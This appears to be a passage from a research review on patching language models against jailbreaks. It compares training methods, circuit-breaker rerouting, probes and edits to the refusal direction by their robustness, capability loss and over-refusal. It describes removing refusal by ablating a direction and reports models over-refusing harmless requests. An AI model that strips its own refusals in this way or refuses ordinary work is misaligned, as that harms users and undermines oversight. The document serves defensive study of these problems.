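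The gpt-oss-20b results are the most useful for judging how much patching harms performance, because both patches reduced the adaptive attacker's measured success to zero. The model patched off-policy solved 6.8% of the mathematics problems, while the other patched model solved 88.4%. The paper describes the off-policy scores as single-digit on all three tests, but the third is 10.2%.

On-policy training still substantially reduced some models' capabilities. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and almost 22 on MATH-500, where it scored less than two points higher than the off-policy version. Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on IFEval. The "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title describes gpt-oss-20b reasonably well, but not Qwen3-8B.

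### Was it the on-policy data?

The two methods differed in more than who wrote the answers. In the jailbreak experiments, the off-policy runs used a learning rate ten times as high. For gpt-oss-20b, they also made about 110 updates (nine passes through 100 prompts in batches of 8), compared with about 16 for the on-policy runs (five passes in batches of 32). Some of the off-policy model's collapse may therefore be due to overtraining, which a gentler off-policy run could have avoided.

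This objection applies less to the same paper's experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Both methods made one pass through the data, and the off-policy learning rate was at most twice the on-policy one. On gpt-oss-20b, the off-policy run made about 190 updates and the on-policy run roughly 890. Yet off-policy training lowered the model's scores by 15 to 35 points across the three capability tests, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. This makes it more likely that on-policy data helps.

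However, training on fixed answers does not always reduce capability. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues trained models to mention relevant safety facts, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers. The off-policy runs made a single pass over three fixed answers for each of 5,616 prompts. Qwen3-4B's scores stayed within the margin of error of the originals under both methods. A larger and more varied set of answers, used once at a low learning rate, may have prevented the damage.

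The evidence on over-refusal is the weakest part of the comparison. Han and colleagues write that off-policy jailbreak training made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests, but they give no figure. They measured over-refusal only in the safety-facts experiment, using harmless questions on similar topics. After on-policy training, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b scored at least as well on these questions as before, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so a long, evasive answer would pass.

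Without a refusal count, the capability scores are also harder to interpret. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The off-policy versions of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b scored 16.7% and 3.5%, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. They might have refused, stopped early or used the wrong format. Refusal is a realistic explanation, because *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a model that refused almost every grade-school mathematics question after safety training. If these models also refused, much of the apparent capability loss would be over-refusal, and they might still be able to answer the questions.

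### What reasoning models lose

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a patch can also damage that reasoning. Of the three models in the jailbreak experiment, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, which ran with reasoning on, had the large losses in science and mathematics. Qwen3-4B, in a version that answers directly, kept its scores in both subjects and got worse mainly at following instructions. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that training on short refusals would disrupt long reasoning more than direct answers.

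In Han and colleagues' sycophancy data for gpt-oss-20b, some answers had no separate reasoning section, usually because the teacher had reached its token limit before finishing. Training on these examples taught the student to skip reasoning, and its performance collapsed. The team removed the faulty examples, which reduced the set from 14,222 pairs to 12,266. The failure came from the format of about one example in seven, so it isn't evidence about where the model represented safety.

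Jailbreak training could have a milder version of the same problem. The teacher's reasoning about an obviously harmful request is often only a sentence or two, followed by a brief refusal. A student trained only on such responses for several passes may learn to reason briefly about everything. On-policy training would not necessarily prevent this, because the student is still trained only on harmful requests. This might help explain why Qwen3-8B got so much worse at mathematics under both methods, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

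Reasoning models' scores also depend on how much text the test allows. In pilot runs, another reasoning model, Nemotron-30B, often exceeded the shorter limits, so the team allowed it 62,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond and 30,000 on MATH-500, compared with a default of 8,192 for the other models. If a patch makes a model reason at greater length, the model can lose points because it reaches the limit before finishing its answer. A fair evaluation would report the length of the reasoning and the number of unfinished answers alongside accuracy.

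Switching to on-policy training recovered only about half of Qwen3-8B's loss on GPQA-Diamond and less than a tenth of its loss on MATH-500.

### How the wording of refusals changes over-refusal

The content of the training answers can matter as much as the method. *Refuse without Refusal* separates a typical refusal into a statement, which is a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. The study trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, and varied only the answers to the harmful ones. Some models were trained on answers with both parts, some on the statement alone, and some on the rationale alone.

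| Model | Refusals in training | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmful requests answered (four jailbreak-style tests) | Average on six capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 21% | 54.08% |
| | Statement only | 48% | 2% | 25% | 53.89% |
| | Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 20% | 53.25% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and rationale | 49% | 0% | 16% | 47.06% |
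| | Statement only | 56% | 1% | 27% | 46.23% |
| | Rationale only | 75% | 6% | 15% | 47.70% |

Removing the stock phrase raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama answered from 39% to 71%. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose by a few points on one of the two tests, and resistance to jailbreak-style prompts hardly changed. Llama answered 80% of the harmless requests when the rationales named the specific danger, compared with 66% when they used vague phrases like "such a request".

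Further tests suggest that the problem is a repeated opening. Moving the same statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 60%. Replacing it with 15 different phrasings raised compliance to 55%. Even a friendly opening can do harm. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless requests. The model can easily learn to start with a fixed opening whenever a request contains alarming words.

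The study tested this link by adding the refusal statement only when a request contained a particular word. With "shoot" as the trigger, compliance with harmless questions containing that word fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 80% for questions containing "drug". The effect was less selective for harmless questions about money, where compliance fell from 60% to 42% even when the trigger was one of the other four words, and to 36% when it was "money" itself.

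These were base models learning to refuse for the first time, so the experiment shows how safety training can tie refusal to surface features. It doesn't show what happens when a developer patches a finished chat model. Still, many patches train on the same type of answer. R2D2 used one fixed refusal string, and continuous adversarial training used "Sorry, I can't do that" for every harmful prompt. The wording of these target answers could cause some of the over-refusal in such patches.

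### What multiple-choice tests miss

In the refusal-wording study, a developer could not have detected the change in mistaken refusals from the average capability score. The three versions of Llama had averages within one percentage point of each other, but their compliance with harmless XSTest requests differed by 32 points. Scores on individual capability tests varied more. With rationales only, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was almost six points lower, but Mistral's was more than four points higher. Five of the six capability tests are multiple choice, and their questions seldom contain alarming words, so they would rarely provoke a mistaken refusal.

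The multiple-choice format may suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options, rewrote questions where necessary, and asked Llama-3.1-8B each one ten times. Llama refused about 10% of the time. When they restored the options and told it to reply with a letter, it almost never refused, even on questions it had mostly refused before. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, although it refused only about 1% of the open questions.

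The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of the drop in refusals. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of a refusal's typical first word was about 0.5 when only the options were added, and about 0.05 when the instruction was added too. The model's activations also changed. On open questions that Llama mostly refused, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction (where 1 means the same direction) was about 0.11 to 0.12. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

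Epifantsev and colleagues then looked for the cause among the model's attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. Ablating the ten heads that contributed most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal's first word from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small and did not appear in Qwen3-8B.

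The study used hazardous questions, so it did not measure over-refusal directly. But if asking a model to answer with a letter stops it from refusing questions about weapons, it should usually also stop it from mistakenly refusing harmless ones. Some multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model has no way to refuse.

Multiple-choice tests can still reveal severe damage from a patch. For example, gpt-oss-20b fell to 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, after off-policy training. But a good score is very little evidence of how often the model will refuse ordinary users. Measuring this requires giving the model harmless requests, some with alarming wording, and having it answer in free text with its chat template on.

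### How much of the cost can change?

The off-policy jailbreak patch lowered gpt-oss-20b's average score on the three capability tests by 69 percentage points, while the on-policy patch lowered it by 6. Using the on-policy patch instead reduced the drop from 14 points to 5 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 24 to 16 for Qwen3-8B. For all three models, the on-policy patch was at least as robust against the adaptive attacker, so weaker patching does not explain the smaller drops.

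Each pair of patches started from identical weights, and therefore identical representations of harm and refusal. The location of safety in the original model therefore cannot by itself explain why one patch had worse side effects than the other. It could make a model more vulnerable to a bad training recipe, which might be one reason the benefit of on-policy training varied so much between models. The on-policy version of gpt-oss-20b shows that the model's safety and mathematical ability can be separated, though anyone who had seen only the off-policy version could have concluded that they couldn't.

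The 16 points that Qwen3-8B still lost may reflect entanglement between refusal and reasoning, or they may come from training only on harmful requests. Adding ordinary mathematics problems to the on-policy training, with the original model as the teacher, would help distinguish these explanations. If the loss disappeared and the patch still blocked jailbreaks, the training data would be the better explanation.

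## Why does representation rerouting appear cheaper?

Han and colleagues used only harmful requests to train their models against jailbreaks, so nothing in the training directly protected ordinary skills such as mathematics. Representation rerouting includes a retain set to protect ordinary skills. Zou and colleagues say the method does little damage to those skills because it acts on activations, but the retain set or the choice of tests could also explain the result.

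### How rerouting works

The training data has two parts. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions from XSTest that sound alarming. Llama-3-8B already refused most plainly worded harmful requests, so for this model the team added refusals to the retain set to preserve that behaviour. They also included harmful answers without the preceding requests, so that training would affect the activations involved in writing harmful text.

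During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. Call the original model's activation h and the new one h′. On the circuit-breaker set, the loss is the cosine of the angle between them, cut off at zero. On the retain set, it is the distance between them:

reroute = max(0, h · h′ / (|h| |h′|))  
retain = |h − h′|

Suppose the original activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the loss is their cosine, (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Training lowers the loss by turning the new activation away from the original. At (4, −3), the activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. At (−3, −4), they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1, but the cutoff keeps the loss at zero, so training never pushes an activation past a right angle. If the original activation on an ordinary sentence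 is (3, 4) and the new one is (3, 4.5), the retain loss is 0.5.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change as training goes on. At step t of T,

total = α(1 − t/2T) × reroute + α(t/2T) × retain

The rerouting loss therefore has the larger weight until the end of training, when the two weights are equal. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and training took 150 steps. Halfway through, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5, so the two examples above would give a total loss of 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. The team applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in every layer up to the 20th. The whole process took 20 minutes on one GPU.

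The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their original direction without specifying a new one, and it doesn't train the model to refuse. Under attack, a rerouted model may begin a harmful answer and then lapse into meaningless text. This stops the jailbreak, but it also means that a test that checks only for refusals can miss the patch's effects on harmless requests.

### The results in 2024

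R2D2 had no proper baseline, but the rerouted models do, because each started from the chat model beside it in this table.

| Measure | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
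| Refusal of ordinary requests (WildChat) | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The models lost little capability on any test. Across the six knowledge and reasoning tests, the largest drop was 2.2 points, for Mistral on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Llama also kept its ability to call software tools correctly, scoring 74.8 before the patch and 76.0 after on a public leaderboard's tests, while the share of harmful tool requests it carried out fell from 58% to 8%.

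Over-refusal rose more noticeably. The team tested for it with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama refused about 11 of them before the patch and 31 after. For the rerouted models, the team looked for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases, so the second count should include some garbled answers. But few of these requests are likely to be near the border between harmless and harmful, where over-refusal usually happens. XSTest does cover that border, but it was in the retain set, so it isn't an independent test.

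### What the first tests missed

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested the rerouted Llama model that Zou and colleagues had released. The original Llama answered 92.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which resemble jailbreaks in style, but the rerouted model answered only 52.4%. Compliance on XSTest hardly changed (85.1% before rerouting and 85.8% after), as expected, since its questions were in the retain set.

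Refusal counts miss some of the damage. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) gave circuit-breaker models 1,320 harmless but alarming requests from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and counted garbled answers separately from refusals. Llama garbled 77.1% of its answers and Mistral 22.1%, often by repeating a fragment of a word over and over. Because a garbled answer contains no refusal, Llama seemed to have improved by 48.6 points on the usual count. It was still fluent on ordinary questions, and its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.18 and its MMLU score by 1.6 points.

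In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) ran stronger tests on the same models and found that the original evaluation had overstated their robustness. This affects the comparison with adversarial training because it is easier to limit the drawbacks of a weak patch. If rerouting blocks fewer jailbreaks than the first results suggested, it should be compared with a milder version of adversarial training, which would probably have smaller drawbacks as well.

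*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which rerouting was applied to a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.6%, but the model still answered 52.8% of plain harmful requests, down from 55.4%. Fine-tuning the same model on refusals cut that figure to 16.3% and raised refusals on XSTest to 58.4%. The two increases in XSTest refusals aren't comparable, because rerouting had barely reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered.

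### Training on outputs or on activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, came closest to directly testing whether acting on activations saves anything. For each of five Google models, they collected 830 to 1,330 jailbroken prompts that the model answered despite refusing the same requests in plain form. They then trained two versions of each model on these pairs of plain and jailbroken prompts.

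One version used a single pass of BCT, the output-based method that Han and colleagues later compared with on-policy training. The other version used activation consistency training (ACT), which pulls the residual stream on the jailbroken prompt towards the original model's values on the plain prompt:

loss = average of |h′(jailbroken prompt) − h(plain prompt)|²

The average covers all layers and the final tokens that the two prompts share. Neither version was trained on harmless requests, so a retain set cannot explain any difference between them.

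The table averages two tests of attack success and two of compliance with harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Attack success: before | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
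| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

On all five models, ACT caused less over-refusal but also stopped fewer jailbreaks. On Gemini, the two methods reduced attack success by similar amounts for each point of harmless compliance lost. ACT reduced attack success by 19.4 points and harmless compliance by 5.5 points, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. BCT reduced them by 51.8 and 18.3 points, or about 2.8 to 1. The harmless tests had only 86 and 105 prompts, so the difference between the ratios means little.

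ACT looks better on Gemma 2 27B, where it cut attack success by two-thirds without any measurable over-refusal. BCT might have done the same with milder settings. The team chose each model's settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and reports that some other BCT settings on Gemini gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT to be either too difficult to train or much more effective than BCT, and write that this expectation "was wrong".

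The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. When the team trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT moved the activations on paired prompts further apart, while ACT hardly raised the probability of the answers BCT trains towards. A model can therefore learn to respond to two prompts alike without representing them alike. Using both methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

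We can learn little about capability from this experiment, because the paper gives no capability scores for the ACT models trained against jailbreaks. BCT's effect on capability varied by model. After jailbreak training, Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9% on MMLU, the same as the untrained model in the sycophancy experiments, but Gemini scored 85.4%, down from 90.3%.

ACT also differs from rerouting in that it pulls activations towards a target, while rerouting pushes them away from their old values. Lu and colleagues compared rerouting itself with fine-tuning on refusals. Both patches drew on the same collection of multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. The table averages results from three such attacks and four over-refusal tests.

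| Model | Patch | Attack success | Over-refusal | School mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39.2% | 9.4% | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| | Refusal fine-tuning | 9.3% | 37.2% | 76.2% | 54.3% |
| | Rerouting | 9.0% | 34.8% | 78.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 59.2% | 8.2% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| | Refusal fine-tuning | 15.0% | 46.7% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| | Rerouting | 11.0% | 31.1% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
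| Mistral-7B | None | 53.2% | 12.1% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| | Refusal fine-tuning | 25.8% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 27.4% |
| | Rerouting | 12.8% | 45.6% | 46.6% | 33.5% |

The two patches made Llama almost equally robust, so their side effects can be compared directly. Rerouting preserved the model's mathematics and coding, while fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score by 3 points and the coding score by 5, or about eight of the coding test's 164 problems. Both patches nearly quadrupled over-refusal. On these attacks, then, rerouting had a modest advantage in capability and almost none in over-refusal. The capability advantage may disappear in larger models, since fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B left its mathematics score within half a point of the original and slightly raised its coding score.

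Rerouting also had a retain set, so this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of acting on activations. Yousefpour and colleagues' results for two other methods suggest that acting on activations is not the deciding factor for capability. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains on outputs to make harmful answers less probable. RMU, a forerunner of rerouting designed to remove hazardous knowledge, pushes harmful activations towards a fixed random direction. On Llama-3-8B, NPO cut average attack success from 34.0% to 10.6%, and RMU cut it to 10.8%.

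If acting on activations were what preserved capability, RMU should have preserved more of it than NPO. But Llama's average over eight capability tests was 67.1 before either patch, 66.7 after NPO and 54.8 after RMU. The NPO model did over-refuse more, answering 43.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts compared with 72.4% for the RMU model. Their average robustness was equal, but NPO was stronger against attacks made of ordinary text and RMU against attackers with some access to the model's internals.

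### What the retain set contributes

In Zou and colleagues' ablations, changing the retain set shifted the balance between robustness and capability. When they left refusals out of Llama's retain set, average attack success over six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's MT-Bench score also fell. The method acted on activations in both versions, and only the retained examples differed.

The form of the rerouting loss also matters. On Mistral, replacing the cosine loss with RMU's random direction lowered attack success from 7.0% to 2.8% and the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. A random target forces a larger change than turning the activation away from its original direction, which may be why the MT-Bench score fell further.

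The retained examples may matter even more for over-refusal. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker version of Llama on a different data mixture, which included harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Their version answered 89.2% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 52.4% for the released version. Average attack success was 8.6% for their version and 8.0% for the released one, and capability was nearly identical. Their version had an advantage on this test because some of its training data came from the same source as the test prompts. Even so, most of the released version's over-refusal on these prompts could have been avoided with little loss of robustness.

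Lu and colleagues took a similar approach in steps. They first rerouted Qwen2.5-7B with multi-turn attacks in the circuit-breaker set, which raised average over-refusal from 8% to 31%. They then added harmless questions that sound alarming, with helpful answers, to the retain set, which lowered over-refusal to 19%. Finally, they added a loss that makes the model's activations on refusals perpendicular to those on the harmless questions, which lowered it to 12%. Attack success rose slightly across the three versions, from 11.0% to 12.8% and then 13.7%, and mathematics and coding scores barely changed.

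The new questions came from the same source as OR-Bench, although the team filtered out overlaps with the test. Adding them cut refusals from 34% to 6% on OR-Bench, but only from about 20% to 18% on XSTest, which uses handwritten questions. The extra loss brought refusals on XSTest down to 10%. Adding even more harmless examples was not a complete remedy either, because it made the model much more vulnerable to attack.

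*X-Boundary* argues that ordinary rerouting leaves the activations of borderline harmless questions mixed in with those of harmful ones, so the patch disrupts both. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) likewise criticizes the circuit-breaker loss for having no term that separates harmless activations from harmful ones. Its own method adds such a term, but the patch can still degrade the model. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, a Mistral model patched with that method gave garbled answers to a third of the OR-Bench requests and lost 32 points on MMLU.

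The weights on the losses can also have a large effect on a patch's side effects. Wertheizer and colleagues' own patch pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from the pattern in a second, frozen model, while other losses protect harmless prompts. They trained four versions of Mistral, varying only the weight on the push and including a weight of zero. Attack success was 2% or less in all four, but over-refusal rose by 4 to 76 points and MT-Bench scores fell by 0.05 to 2.34.

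Other recent methods also reportedly cause little loss of capability or added over-refusal. *HARC*, which trains the harmfulness and refusal directions together, reports no loss of capability and no added over-refusal. Yousefpour and colleagues' representation bending, which adds a KL penalty on harmless text to its losses on activations, reduced Llama's average attack success to 3.1%. Llama's capability score fell from 67.1 to 65.9, and its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 92.0% to 89.2%.

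### Reading harm without rerouting it

A patch's low cost doesn't by itself show whether the model already had a usable harm signal or learned one from the patch. An experiment by Zou and colleagues helps settle this. They left the chat models unchanged and trained small classifiers, called harmfulness probes, on the same circuit-breaker and retain sets. The probes read the activations at each token of the answer, from layer 16 in Mistral and the final layer in Llama. If a probe flagged any token as harmful, the system stopped the answer and gave a refusal instead.

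The team set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse about as many WildChat requests as the rerouted model. The table shows the average attack success rate over five conditions, one of which had no attack.

| Defence | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: WildChat refusals | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: WildChat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
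| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

The neural-network probe achieved about 96% of rerouting's reduction in attack success on Mistral and 87% on Llama. The probe doesn't change the model's weights, so any answer it lets through is the one the original model would have given. Most of rerouting's benefit was therefore available from information already present in the chat models as they generated their answers, which is good evidence for disconnected safety.

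The probes had an easier test than rerouting did, since the attackers did not know about them and did not try to avoid detection. They were also run on the answer, so they show that a model represents harm in what it is writing, which is weaker than showing that it recognises a harmful request before answering. *SoK* (2026), a later survey of jailbreak robustness, also found that a detector using a model's hidden states did well. Against one adaptive attack on Mistral, the detector succeeded every time and circuit breakers succeeded 89.9% of the time. Most of the defences the survey tested had little effect on mathematics and logic.

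It is less clear that this information amounts to one general signal of harm. Zou and colleagues divided their circuit-breaker set into six categories, trained a separate Llama model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strongest within the category used for training. If all harms shared a single representation, training on any category should have protected about equally well against the others. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities protected against the rest better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Protection carried over more evenly in Mistral, so the answer may depend on the model. In Llama, at least, how widely a patch protected the model depended heavily on which harms its developers had thought to include.

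## What do edits to the refusal direction show?

Zou and colleagues' probes read a model's activations without changing them. Other experiments change the activations directly, by removing or adding a direction, and record what the model does next. These experiments involve no retraining, so a patch's training data or method can't explain the results. The edits therefore look like a cleaner test of where the model represents refusal.

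### One direction in 13 models

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation. For each model, the team calculated the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at many points in the network and kept the direction that worked best.

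To test whether refusal needs this direction, they ablated it, so the models could no longer represent anything along it, and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of these, but the ablated ones refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it to the activations while the models read 100 harmless instructions. The models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga.

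Ablation had little effect on other abilities. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

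In 11 of the 13 models, the changes on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics were small enough to be noise. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A model can do well on some of its questions, such as those about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, by declining to answer, so part of the drop may come from the missing refusals. The opposite edit supports this explanation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, added a refusal direction to Llama-2-7B alongside another edit, and the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6, apparently because it declined more questions.

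Arditi and colleagues chose each direction partly for its low side effects, so their results show that an edit with few side effects exists, which is a weaker claim than that edits to refusal generally have few side effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) applied the same selection procedure to Qwen2.5-7B and found only one candidate that reliably caused refusal and stayed under the limit on side effects. Across seven newer models, ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points and MMLU scores by up to 2.6 points.

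The team then used gradient descent to search for better directions, with a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. This reduced the TruthfulQA losses to between 1.8 and 4.4 points. The MMLU results are less informative for the two Gemma 2 models, which scored 30.5% and 34.8% before any edit, not far above guessing.

### What cheap removal proves

These results show that a model can solve mathematics problems and recall facts without the refusal direction. This is evidence against one form of entangled safety, in which general ability depends on refusal.

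Refusal could still depend on the model's other capabilities, because the model has to understand a request to decide whether to refuse it. Ablating the refusal direction leaves that understanding in place and only stops it from affecting the answer. We can therefore infer very little from how easy it is to remove refusal about how hard it would be to make refusal robust, so that the model reliably refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

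There is also a geometric reason to expect an asymmetry. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmless prompt was at 2.8 along the refusal direction. Ablation moves it by 2.8, to zero, while steering moves it by 5, to the old harmful average. The numbers differ in real models, but steering strong enough to cause refusal will usually give ordinary prompts unusual activations.

Making a model refuse more often is easy. Wollschläger and colleagues found it significantly easier to cause refusal than to remove it. But it is harder to make the model refuse more of the harmful requests without also refusing more of the harmless ones, because the edit has to distinguish between the two.

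### Does the direction represent refusal or harm?

Arditi and colleagues warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their experiments cannot settle this, because if a sense of danger triggers refusal, removing either the sense of danger or the refusal signal will stop the model from refusing, and adding either will make it refuse. When the edit made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga, its response described yoga as something that "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". We would expect this if the edit had made the model register danger, but the model might also have produced a reason to fit a refusal it was already giving.

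More recent measurements suggest that harm is a large part of what the standard refusal direction represents. That direction comes from contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared it with directions from other pairs of prompt groups in Gemma-2-9B. If it mainly represented refusal, contrasting refused and answered prompts that are all harmless should give a similar direction, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.10. When the prompts were all harmful, the similarity was 0.47, so the standard direction probably mixes harm and refusal. Other experiments try to isolate a separate harmfulness direction.

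### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues collected prompts that call for 11 kinds of refusal. Six involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Four involve requests that are incomplete, have no answer that can be determined, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as human. The prompts for the last kind come from XSTest. For each kind, they contrasted 32 prompts with 32 harmless ones in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

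The resulting directions differed substantially. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while those for XSTest and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, because fresh samples of the same kind of prompt gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95. The paper calls the XSTest direction "over-refusal", but its description of the data places XSTest's unsafe prompts in the refusal set, so the direction probably doesn't represent mistaken refusals.

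Steering along these different directions had nearly the same effect on behaviour. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, but any strong enough push towards refusal would do that. The table therefore compares five directions at lower strengths, where Gemma refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests.

| Direction | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
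|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| XSTest | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The directions unrelated to safety needed twice the strength but produced almost the same trade-off. The team chose half of the harmless prompts because they tend to cause mistaken refusals, so over-refusal would be lower in ordinary use.

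It is unclear whether steering Gemma at the lowest strength helped. The steered model refused 89% to 97% of the harmful requests and only 20% to 29% of the harmless ones. That would be a large improvement on both counts if unsteered Gemma refused half of each, as the test design implies. But the team found that unsteered Llama refused 44% of the harmful requests and 26% of the harmless ones, so the 50% assumption may be wrong for Gemma too.

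The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reasons the model gave. When the team steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all of its refusals of harmful requests cited its limits as an AI. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its responses described the request as unclear. A patch that pushes a model towards refusal could therefore make it decline a dangerous request for an irrelevant reason, and a user might easily get around that refusal by rephrasing.

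Adding any of the 11 directions could make Gemma refuse almost everything, but removing any one of them overturned at most 14.1% of its refusals. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

In a separate test, removing a safety-derived direction had a much larger effect, but only on some kinds of refusal. Before the removal, Gemma refused every test prompt that called for refusal. Afterward, it refused none of the prompts about hate speech or crimes, but still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of each of the other three kinds unrelated to safety. This makes sense, because a model that cannot see a picture has a reason to decline that is unrelated to harm. Llama and Qwen showed a similar pattern, but their results are harder to interpret because the test used prompts that Gemma had refused.

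### Shared and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study why such different directions have the same effect. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers infer its meaning from the text that activates it.

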